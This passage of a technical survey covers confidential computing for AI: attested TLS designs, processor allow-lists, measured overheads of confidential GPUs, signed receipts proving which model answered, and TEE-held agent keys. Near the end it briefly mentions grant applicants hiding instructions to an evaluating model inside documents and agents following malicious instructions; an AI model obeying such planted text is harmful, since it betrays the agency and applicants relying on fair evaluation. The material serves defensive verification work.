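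Sardar believes that this approach can tie a report to the data key and urges developers to move to it. Sardar also co-authored the leading proposal of this kind, which is a reason to want other people to examine it before anyone treats "no known attacks" as proof. The affected vendors have acknowledged the attacks, so Sardar's co-authorship doesn't cast doubt on them.

### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, aims for the same protection without changes to the application or its TLS library. A small program inside the confidential VM watches the handshake and notes which key share the server sent. It then requests a report that contains

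*b* = H(server role, group, *Y*)

where *Y* is the server's key share and "group" identifies the public numbers used in the exchange. A second program on the client's computer lets the client's first message through and holds back everything after it. It computes *b* from the share that the client actually received, compares it with the report and releases the data only if they match.

In the earlier example, the genuine server's share is 19, so the report covers 19. Suppose a thief has stolen the secret key of the start-up's certificate. If the thief sends a new share, 10, made from the secret number 3, the client computes the hash for 10, finds that it doesn't match the report, and rejects the report. If the thief forwards the genuine 19, the report matches, but the thief can't compute the shared secret without the server's secret number, 15. The attack succeeds only if the thief also extracts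 the 15 from the VM, and that number works for only one connection.

Gu and colleagues give a written proof of this under stated assumptions, including that the VM keeps the secret number inside and that the attacker has no compromised TEE that the client's policy would accept. They also had to switch off two TLS features that speed up repeat connections by reusing old keys.

TLSLatch added little delay to ordinary TLS. A 1 KB request took between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds longer, depending on the client's operating system. A 64 MB transfer took at most 4.6% longer, because the client-side program stops handling traffic once it has approved the connection.

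The rate of new connections is a more serious limit. The hardware took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, and with 64 requests at a time the server handled 271 per second, compared with roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS. This would matter much less for an inference server whose clients keep their connections open. A batch mode restores 94% of the normal rate by covering many connections with one report, but confirmation took more than four seconds on average. By then the records have left the hospital, so this mode can detect an attack but not prevent it.

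All the measurements come from confidential VMs on processors from the Chinese company Hygon. The figures for TDX and SEV-SNP may differ, because the time to produce a report depends on the hardware. TLSLatch also requires the TLS connection to end inside the VM. Many cloud services end it at a gateway that distributes requests among servers, so they need a second layer of encryption between the client and the VM.

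### The program outside the enclave

Even when a connection is correctly bound to an SGX enclave, part of the application may go unchecked. An ordinary program outside the enclave, the host program, calls the enclave's functions and receives the results, and a malicious host program can call a genuine enclave too. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS so that the report also covers the host program. A background program measures the host program's code whenever it calls the enclave, and a TPM protects the record.

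PRA-TLS has a much larger trusted computing base than SGX, since it includes the firmware, the bootloader, the Linux kernel and the measuring program. Sasaki and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot modify the kernel after boot, whereas SGX was designed for a kernel that may be hostile. PRA-TLS therefore suits an organisation that wants to detect altered applications on machines it runs itself, but offers little to a customer who distrusts the operator.

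### The SEAT working group

The IETF's SEAT working group aims to standardise attested TLS. Its charter, on the IETF page *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, keeps ordinary server authentication, so an attestation report cannot replace the certificate. The charter also forbids changes to existing TLS messages and to how TLS derives keys, and calls for formal analysis alongside the design work.

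The group has made slow progress. At its March 2026 meeting, only 7 of the 26 people who answered had read the latest version of the proposal for attestation during the handshake, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. The IETF's list of SEAT documents shows that by late September the group had adopted one document, on use cases. The two main rival protocols, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation after it, were still individual proposals.

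The first of these now also includes a later round of attestation. Sardar and colleagues concede that the later round may prevent relay attacks, but ask what the earlier one then adds. Unless supporters of the combined design can name a security property that only the combination provides, the simpler design looks better. Until the group decides, each vendor has to build its own protocol, and several have introduced the same flaw by doing so.

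### Which machine, and whose

Even a perfect channel binding proves only that the hospital is connected to some genuine machine running the right software. After TEE.fail, it also matters who can physically open that machine. Verifiers can identify the machine because every major server TEE exposes a unique processor identifier, in either the attestation report or the chip maker's certificates. The simplest defence is to accept only processors on an approved list, as some blockchain services already do.

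The methods differ mainly in who compiles the list and how. AMD can issue a cloud company its own signing key, the VLEK, which replaces the chip's key and shows which company's machine signed a report. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a server's owner sign a statement about its identifier. The scheme by Rezabek and colleagues has a cloud company certify a TPM in its server and ties the TEE's report to that TPM. Sakurai objects that this adds the TPM's weaknesses and a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report.

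Proof of Cloud, an alliance of independent organisations, keeps a shared registry that links processors to physical locations. Members sign the registry and can only add to it. To register a machine, they may visit it in person, attach tamper-evident radio tags or collect cryptographic evidence from the provider. The process is laborious, but because a majority must approve each entry, no company can add a machine alone.

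TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, lets any organisation vouch for its own machines. An administrator reads the processor's identifier from data signed by the chip maker, and the organisation issues a certificate for that identifier. A client that trusts the organisation checks the attestation report, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

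A report forged with an Intel key from the thief's own server fails this check because the key's certificate identifies the thief's processor. The check added about 5 milliseconds to verification for both TDX and SGX. Sakurai also tested SEV-SNP and, because CCA processors were not yet available, an emulated version of CCA.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud company, with AMD | SEV-SNP |
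| Platform Ownership Endorsements | Owner of the server | SGX, TDX |
| Rezabek and colleagues' scheme | Cloud company, through a TPM | TEEs on servers with a TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, by majority | Processors with an identifier |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the client trusts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA |

Channel binding is still needed when the verifier checks the identifier. If an attacker steals an ephemeral key from an approved server through software alone, the relayed report contains an approved identifier and passes that check.

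### Trusting the operator again

These lists bring back some of the trust in the operator that TEEs were meant to remove, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which attackers the user needs to guard against. Sakurai states that TEE Anchor does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines or who tampered with the hardware before delivery. The organisation is responsible for preventing both.

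| Attacker | Attestation alone | Attestation and an approved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator who works only through software, flaws and side channels aside | Stopped | Stopped |
| Outsider with an interposer on a machine at home | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Outsider who forges reports with a key from that machine | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Technician with an interposer in the approved data centre | Not stopped | Not stopped |
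| Operator that tampers with machines it vouches for | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The lists help against outsiders. The customer still has to trust the operator, but only to guard its hardware and keep an honest list, which is narrower than the trust customers place in an ordinary cloud company.

Who vouches for a machine matters as much as the method. If the start-up owns its servers and signs their certificates, the hospital has only the start-up's word that the machines are its own. An outside body such as Proof of Cloud can confirm where a machine was when its members registered it, but the company that runs the building still decides who enters the server room afterwards. Lists of registered machines also favour large operators with established data centres. A network that lets anyone contribute a machine, as some blockchain services do, has to give up some of that openness to use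 such a list.

A hospital mainly worried about an outside thief should therefore require both channel binding and an approved machine. If the hospital is worried about its cloud provider, it gains nothing from the provider's own endorsement of the machine, and would have to put the servers in a facility where someone else controls physical access.

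## The cost in inference and training

Giving the hospital this protection costs the start-up money, because a server in confidential mode answers fewer requests. Published figures for the throughput loss, the percentage drop in tokens per second, range from nothing measurable to more than 50%. The arithmetic barely slows down. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that large matrix multiplications, the main work of a language model, ran 0.2% slower on Nvidia's B300. The losses come from moving commands and data into and out of a GPU, so they depend on how often the software does this.

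Hardware costs rise by a larger percentage than throughput falls. If throughput falls by a third, the start-up needs 50% more servers to serve the same customers, because 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

### How a server produces an answer

An inference server first processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. This phase, called prefill, keeps the GPU busy with arithmetic. In the next phase, called decode, the server generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. Servers combine many users' requests into a batch, and each decode step adds one token to every answer in the batch.

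The CPU directs this work through kernel launches, which are commands to run programs, called kernels, on the GPU. One step can take hundreds of launches. To save time, the software can record a fixed series of launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU replays with a single command.

If a model is too large for one GPU, the start-up has to divide it. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer's weights, so each GPU computes only part of the layer's result. An operation called an all-reduce then adds the parts and gives every GPU the total. For example, if four GPUs hold the partial results 3, 5, 2 and 4 for one activation, all four hold 14 after the all-reduce and can continue. The GPUs perform two all-reduces in every layer, so they exchange data many times for each token.

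### Results on the H100

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on H100 machines rented from Microsoft, with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as prompts became longer and batches larger. The mode adds a roughly constant delay to each kernel launch and small transfer, which matters less when each step contains more arithmetic.

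Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a single H100 in Google's cloud. They sent ten requests a second to Mistral-7B and five to the larger Qwen3-30B. In confidential mode, throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the non-confidential throughput. The average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, respectively.

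Wang and colleagues also increased the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stopped rising. In confidential mode, Qwen3-30B peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. Without protection, throughput rose until there were 40 requests in progress, reaching 1.01 per second. With 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server was already at its limit. An average loss is therefore a poor guide to what users experience on a busy server. The team suggests reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

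Wang and colleagues did not profile their system, so it is unclear why they measured losses two to four times as large as Chrapek's. A larger model does not necessarily have a higher overhead. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports an added latency of less than 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model on an H100 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private AI services, puts the usual overhead in production at 5–7%.

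### Doing without a GPU

Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel server processors, using their built-in units for matrix arithmetic. On a single processor, SGX lost 4.8–6.2% of throughput compared with the bare machine, and TDX lost 5.5–10.7%. Part of the TDX loss comes from running in a virtual machine. Compared with an ordinary VM, TDX lost 3.0–7.0%.

Overhead was much higher on two processors, at 12–24% for TDX and as much as 230% for SGX. Neither technology handled data placement well, so a processor often had to fetch data from the other's memory over an encrypted link. The 70-billion-weight model needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the researchers' limit for comfortable reading.

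For a small model with few users, a CPU can be cheaper. At the cloud prices Chrapek and colleagues used, a token from the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as one from a TDX machine when the server handled one short request at a time. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also made the GPU more cost-competitive. A hospital department with a 7-billion-weight model and occasional questions could therefore do without a GPU and GPU attestation.

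Hospitals also often connect a model to a database of documents. Chrapek and colleagues found that running such a system, including the database, inside TDX made it 6–7% slower.

### What each command costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements for Blackwell GPUs, taken on a server with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing services and benefits if the overhead looks low. But each pair of runs they compared used the same GPUs, disks and model files, and differed only in whether TDX and the GPU's confidential mode were on. They did not measure how long attestation and VM startup take.

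Asad and Grunseid divide the cost into a fixed charge for every command that the CPU sends to a GPU and a charge on the encrypted traffic between GPUs. They measured the first with a small test program that contained no inference software. A kernel launch took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, where the CPU sends commands over an encrypted channel. In decode, this gives

added time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

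They applied the formula to Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. vLLM uses CUDA graphs but interrupts them at every attention layer, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. They estimate that this leaves about 185 commands per step, which add about 2.2 milliseconds at 12 microseconds each. The unprotected server produced 1,772 tokens per second in batches of eight, so each step took 4.5 milliseconds. The extra 2.2 milliseconds makes each step about 50% longer, which should cut throughput by a third, to about 1,190 tokens per second, close to the measured 1,179.

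This close agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because Asad and Grunseid obtained the number 185 by dividing the measured delay by the time per command. To test the formula, they would have to count the commands separately. They did know the count in their own test program, which imitates a decode step with about 181 launches.

| How the CPU sends the work | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Added time |
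|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

The formula predicts that the separate launches add 2,172 microseconds, but in the test program they added 3,714, or about 20 per launch. The overhead per launch also grows when several GPUs work together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with all eight GPUs in one protected group. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that launch overhead on a B300 doubled when going from one GPU to several. This did not happen on Hopper, and Verma and Drean could not explain the increase.

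The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the delay, with 12 microseconds as a minimum. It can still be used to find the most useful remedy, which is to put the whole step into one CUDA graph. Doing so cut the slowdown from 140% to 4%.

Some software cannot use CUDA graphs. Tinfoil describes a test in which the policy organisation Pour Demain examined the internal activations of GLM-5.1, a 744-billion-parameter model, on eight confidential H200s. The overhead was 33–38%, mostly because of how the examination software runs the model. An outside auditor could use this method to study a model without being able to copy it.

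### Why stock software loses a third

Asad and Grunseid measured throughput losses on a single B200 of 34–39% with the standard version of SGLang, another open-source inference server, and under 1% with a patched version. Most of the difference comes from one very small copy at the end of each decode step.

The server's scheduler, which runs on the CPU, normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still computing the current one. It requests a copy of the new tokens and continues without waiting for the copy to finish. In confidential mode, the copy has to pass through the staging buffer, and the CPU has to decrypt it. The request now returns only when the copy is complete, so the scheduler has to wait. The GPU finishes its step and is then idle until the scheduler has prepared the next one.

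With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. A model whose design prevents the CPU and GPU from working at the same time lost only 1.7–2.8% on the same unpatched software, because losing that overlap could not slow it down.

The patch hands the copy to a separate thread. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler can continue. With this and other changes, Qwen2.5-72B showed no measurable loss at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

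The headline comparison overstates the patch's benefit, because the 34–39% comes from a model with 8 billion weights and the figure below 1% from one with 72 billion. Any fixed delay would be a smaller share of the larger model's longer steps. However, Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection, so it does seem to remove most of the loss.

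Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM on a B300 but blamed a different operation. Yin works for Phala, which makes the dstack software used in the TEE.fail experiments. When the two profiled a 27-billion-weight model, 1,138 small copies to the GPU accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of added time, and they ruled out kernel launches after a separate test. Rewriting the copies barely helped, but using a setting that turns off the overlap did help.

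| vLLM on one B300, 128 simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

With the overlap off, confidential mode reduces performance by about 1%. The start-up still gets 9% less performance than with the best unprotected setting, because the overlap improves performance when it works. The two teams disagree about which operation causes the delay, but both trace the loss to software written as if the CPU need not wait for a copy.

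Yin and Wang also tried moving the blocking copy to another thread. At 512 simultaneous requests, this raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. That closed about half of the gap. They write that the change closes up to 92% of it, but 92% is the share of unprotected throughput that the server reached.

### Energy and memory

In the test with Qwen3-8B, confidential mode raised the GPU's energy per token by 29%, from 0.062 to 0.080 joules. Power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by a larger percentage, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. For the model without overlap, energy per token was almost the same in both modes. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, because the GPU draws less power when it waits, but this holds only when the throughput loss is small.

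Confidential mode also reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory, which is about 0.4% of the 183 GB available.

### Traffic between GPUs

Running a model on several GPUs adds another slowdown, because Blackwell encrypts the traffic between them. On four B200s, the all-reduce rate fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, which Asad and Grunseid misreport as 10%. The rate for all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU sends different data to each of the others, fell from 149 to 130 GB per second, or 13%.

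Encryption explains only part of the slowdown. Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between GPUs on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which does not encrypt its NVLink traffic. They suspect bookkeeping by the GPU's firmware, but that code is closed source. The second part of the cost model should include a fixed delay per exchange as well as a delay per byte. In decode, the fixed delay probably matters more, because each all-reduce moves little data.

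Confidential mode also disables an optimization on Blackwell. The switches between the GPUs can normally add up partial results, but in this mode the GPUs have to do it because the switches are outside the protected boundary and receive only ciphertext.

Asad and Grunseid measured the combined effect on MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. They gave it 32 simultaneous requests with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Single runs at the same setting varied, with a loss of 4.8% in one series and 1.1% in another. They therefore repeated the test five times in each mode, in two sessions, and got median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

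On four GPUs instead of eight, the loss was 1.5%, and throughput was 94% of the eight-GPU figure. So a start-up with eight GPUs would do better to run two copies of this model on four GPUs each, with or without confidential mode. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6 on unpatched software. For a single request, the model kept 59% of its normal performance on four B300s and 46% on eight.

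The loss is larger for short answers, and was 14.4% on eight GPUs with answers of 256 tokens. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the all-reduces in prefill, which move far more data than those in decode. A long answer spreads the prefill overhead over more tokens. The times for 32 answers, calculated from their throughput figures, fit this explanation.

| Answer length | Unprotected | Confidential | Added time | Throughput loss |
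|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 4.8 s | 5.6 s | 0.8 s | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 7.1 s | 7.9 s | 0.8 s | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 12.8 s | 13.8 s | 1.0 s | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens (first repeated session) | 25.3 s | 26.3 s | 0.9 s | 3.6% |

The added time hardly changes, so it seems to arise once per request rather than once per token. It is less certain that encrypted prompt traffic causes it. In another test, 16 requests with prompts of 32,768 tokens contained 16 times as much prompt text. If the delay grew with the amount of prompt text, it would have added well over ten seconds to a 28-second run, but Asad and Grunseid measured no loss. That was a single run, and they do not discuss the conflict.

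### How far the measurements agree

Other measurements on Blackwell differ mostly according to the software. All the tests in this table used B300s.

| Source | Model and software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Qwen3.5-397B, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B at about one request per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | Two dense models, stock software | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | Two mixture-of-experts models, stock software | 25–28% |
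| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, stock vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, stock vLLM | 30–57% |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings tested reached that, and the average loss was 3.9%. The result for GPT-OSS-120B shows that light traffic can hide the slowdown, because a server that is idle much of the time can take longer over each step and still answer every request.

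The relative loss tends to grow as GPUs become faster, because the arithmetic takes less time while the crossings between CPU and GPU take as long as before. In Yin and Wang's tests, a workload that lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 lost about 26% on a B300. Some techniques for speeding up models also lose their advantage. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, requires more crossings. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, to about 70%.

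Everyone who has published these Blackwell figures makes the hardware or sells services that depend on it. Their interests differ, since a company that sells optimised software also gains from showing how badly the standard version performs. Chrapek's team, which tested the H100, is academic but had some support from Intel. The low single-digit losses are credible for patched software on a busy server, since Nvidia and Confidential AI both measured them. A start-up that installs a standard inference server should expect to lose between a tenth and a third of its performance, and perhaps more than half if it spreads a model over eight GPUs and has few requests.

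### Moving large amounts of data

Ordinary decoding moves only a few kilobytes per token between CPU and GPU, but loading a model moves all of its weights. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that confidential computing cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second. The CPU encrypts this data in software, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core per GPU does the encryption, however many threads the program uses.

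vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B's 59 GiB of files. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels to the GPU in advance and sending parts of the model through them in parallel. They timed the loaders only in confidential mode, so the 287 seconds may include delays unrelated to encryption. Loading time determines how quickly the start-up can recover from a failure or add a server when demand rises.

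The same bottleneck affects servers that move saved prompt results out of the GPU to make room and bring them back later. In one test of this setup, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off the scheduler's overlap reduced it to 413 milliseconds.

### Training and fine-tuning

Training processes large batches and needs few transfers from the CPU, but the GPUs have to combine their results in every step. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s, and Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public models (trained them further on new data). The table gives the increase in time per step and the equivalent throughput loss.

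| Job | Eight GPUs | Longer steps | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | B200 | 13% | 12% |
| Same model, FP8 | B200 | 24% | 19% |
| Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | B200 | 11% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | B300 | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | B300 | 42% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | H200 | 22% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | H200 | 48% | 32% |

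Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode adds 10–13% to training time, but that range excludes their result for FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits to speed up arithmetic. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to an FP8 step and 1.85 seconds to a 16-bit step. They argue that faster arithmetic makes communication a larger share of each step. But their FP8 steps took longer than the 16-bit ones even without protection, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95. Similar traffic should also have added a similar amount of time in both formats, so something else must contribute.

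LoRA fine-tunes a model by changing only a small set of added weights. This reduces the arithmetic in each step but not the number of commands and exchanges, so the fixed overhead makes up more of the total time. Verma's and Drean's teams ran each job once per mode and used different training software from each other, so the table cannot show whether fine-tuning inherently has more overhead than other training. At the worst of these rates, a job that takes a day on ordinary hardware would take about a day and a half.

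An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported much larger slowdowns. Training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. Verma and Drean say that this work used emulated drivers. It also assumes that the GPUs encrypt every message to each other, which Hopper's released multi-GPU mode does not do. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the benefit of larger messages is consistent with the fixed overhead per exchange that Verma and Drean measured on real hardware.

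Companies already fine-tune models inside TEEs. Tinfoil (2026) describes a system that Workshop Labs is building on Tinfoil's platform to fine-tune large open models on customers' encrypted data. Training runs inside the TEE on several GPUs, and the resulting weights never leave it. According to Tinfoil, Workshop Labs itself cannot see the data.

### Beyond one server

Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs in many servers, which exchange results over a network at every training step. Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card access GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks it. The card is outside the protected boundary and the host can control it, so direct access could expose the weights to the host in plaintext. To grant access, software would have to give the card a handle to the GPU's memory, and Nvidia's operations guide rules out passing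 such handles across the boundary.

The GPU must instead encrypt the data and send it through the staging buffer to the confidential VM, which decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and sends it to the other server. There the same steps happen in reverse. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential GPU machines that communicate this way, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones.

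Suppose many machines each hold a copy of a model with 70 billion weights and combine their updates after every step. At two bytes per weight, the updates take up 140 GB. In the usual form of all-reduce, where the machines pass data around a ring, each machine sends nearly twice that, about 280 GB. This takes 7 seconds at 40 GB per second and 93 seconds at 3 GB per second. Real training runs divide the model among machines and send updates while they compute, which can hide a 7-second delay but probably not a 93-second one. On these figures, the network would slow a large training run far more than any slowdown measured inside one server.

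Inference services face the same obstacle if they use separate servers for prefill and decode, a common arrangement at large scale. The prefill server has to send its intermediate results to the decode server quickly, usually by RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect this transfer to be harder in confidential mode, but they did not test it.

TDISP could remove the detour by letting the VM trust both the GPU and the network card, but Asad and Grunseid had no hardware and drivers that supported it. Larger protected systems also help, since a confidential job on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack could use 72 GPUs before it had to cross an ordinary network. A run on 10,000 GPUs would still span about 140 racks.

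Nobody appears to have published measurements of training or inference across several confidential GPU servers. The training benchmarks described here used at most eight GPUs, and none of these sources reports a confidential training run at the scale of the leading models. The evidence so far supports running and fine-tuning a model within one protected server, but the overhead of training a frontier model under the same protection is unknown.

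## Proving which model gave an answer

A start-up can cut its costs by advertising a large model and answering with a smaller one. The attestation described so far may not reveal this, because an approved inference server can load any weights the start-up supplies. Discussions of "verified AI" often conflate four claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The machine is a genuine TEE | Chip maker's signature on the attestation report |
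| It runs this serving software | Measurement of the software |
| The software loaded these weights | Hash of the weights, taken at loading |
| This answer came from those weights | Signed receipt for the answer |

A failure in any row undermines the rows below it. An attacker who can forge an attestation report, as in TEE.fail, can claim that any software ran with any weights and gave any answer.

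### Identifying the weights

The launch measurement usually leaves out the weights, because the server loads them later from separate files. To cover them, the serving software can hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in an attestation report. It has to hash the copy in protected memory, because the host could change the file on disk after the software checked it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, did this on a TDX server with an H100. Hashing models with 7 to 9 billion weights took about a minute each time the server started.

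The hospital also needs to know which hash to expect, and a signed model manifest can supply it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that lists the hash of every file in a model's package under a single signature. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration files. A change to either can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

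The manifest shows who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that a remote server is running that model, so the hospital has to compare the manifest with the hash in the attestation report. A start-up can publish the manifest while keeping the model files secret.

### A receipt, field by field

The serving software generates a pair of keys inside the TEE when it starts and puts the public key, or its hash, in the attestation report. It then signs each receipt with the secret key, because requesting a new hardware report for every answer would be slow on a busy server. In one of Duddu and He's tests, hardware attestation took 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant, and signing with a key inside the TEE took about half a millisecond.

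The receipt contains hashes of the weights, the system prompt (the start-up's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompt and the answer, along with a nonce from the user. Suppose the hospital asks whether two drugs interact, and hashes have only two digits.

| Field | Honest value | Hospital compares it with | Substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42 | Published manifest | Smaller model | Receipt contains 71 |
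| System prompt | 17 | Hash the start-up published | Added instruction to favour one company's drugs | Receipt contains 55 |
| Prompt | 63 | Prompt it sent | Question shortened to save tokens | Receipt contains 38 |
| Answer | 29 | Text it received | Answer edited after leaving the TEE | Text hashes to 90 |
| Nonce | 08 | Number it sent | Old receipt used again | Receipt contains 03 |

The start-up cannot change a number without invalidating the signature, and it cannot sign the altered version because the signing key stays in the TEE. If the system prompt is secret, the hospital can tell only that it has not changed since the start-up published its hash. Someone else has to read the prompt to judge whether it is acceptable.

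The signature proves that the approved software signed these five values together, but it does not directly prove that the software computed the answer from the weights it hashed. To establish that, somebody has to read the serving software's source code and check that it cannot sign an answer obtained elsewhere, for example from another company's model over the internet.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a fuller receipt for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant proposals. An applicant can hide instructions to the model in a document, so the agency strips out invisible text before the model reads it. The receipt contains a hash of the submitted file and a hash of the cleaned text. An auditor can repeat the cleaning to check whether the agency also removed something it should have kept. Bicakci prefers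 that an independent body keep the list of approved models and scoring rules, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest.

Receipts are harder to check if a reseller or gateway between the user and the model rewrites prompts or answers. *AEX* (2026) proposes a chain of receipts in which each intermediary signs the hash of the text it received and the hash of the text it passed on. The user checks that the chain is unbroken up to the text on the screen, but has to trust each intermediary that signed.

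*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found no vendor that issues a certificate covering the prompt, the model's weights and the answer. The closest products were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning.

### EnclaveX

A cloud customer's own administrators can be a threat too. On a server that runs Kubernetes, an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential VM after it has started, with full rights and without changing its launch measurement. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, presented an end-to-end design in June 2026 that gives secrets to one application and not to the VM as a whole:

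1. The user attests a configuration service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it a policy.
2. The VM boots, and a module in its kernel collects attestation reports for the VM and the GPU.
3. The service checks the reports and issues a signing key to the VM.
4. The module hashes the AI application and signs the result. If it matches the policy, the service releases the decryption keys to the application.

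The guest's kernel also blocks memory dumps, so an administrator who gets into the guest should be unable to copy the application's data. EnclaveX provides evidence about the machine and the application and can restrict which application decrypts a model, but it does not include a receipt for individual answers.

On an H200, confidential mode reduced throughput by 35.0–62.8% compared with an unprotected VM, and EnclaveX itself added no measurable loss. Attesting the VM and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the application added about 15 milliseconds. These times leave out part of the check because Schambach and colleagues had pre-production hardware, so they skipped Intel's verification of the quote and any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise. They also claim that EnclaveX withstands memory probing, but TDX's deterministic encryption does not support that claim.

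### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out actions, such as sending messages or making payments. Most agent software identifies an agent only by a name or an access key in a configuration file, which anyone running the agent can copy. An agent in a TEE can generate its own secret key there and have the matching public key included in the attestation report. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, notes that even the person who deployed such an agent cannot extract the secret key or sign in the agent's place.

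*AgentKernel* (2026) also keeps the signing key away from the agent's own code. A separate trusted component holds the key, optionally in a TEE, and signs a record of each action. An agent that follows malicious instructions therefore cannot leak the key, though it could still request signatures for harmful actions.

If the TEE is intact, a signature from such a key shows that a particular measured program took part in the action, but it may not show which model made the decision. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation that also covers the weights can identify the model, but only if the model runs inside the TEE, and many agents call a model on someone else's servers.

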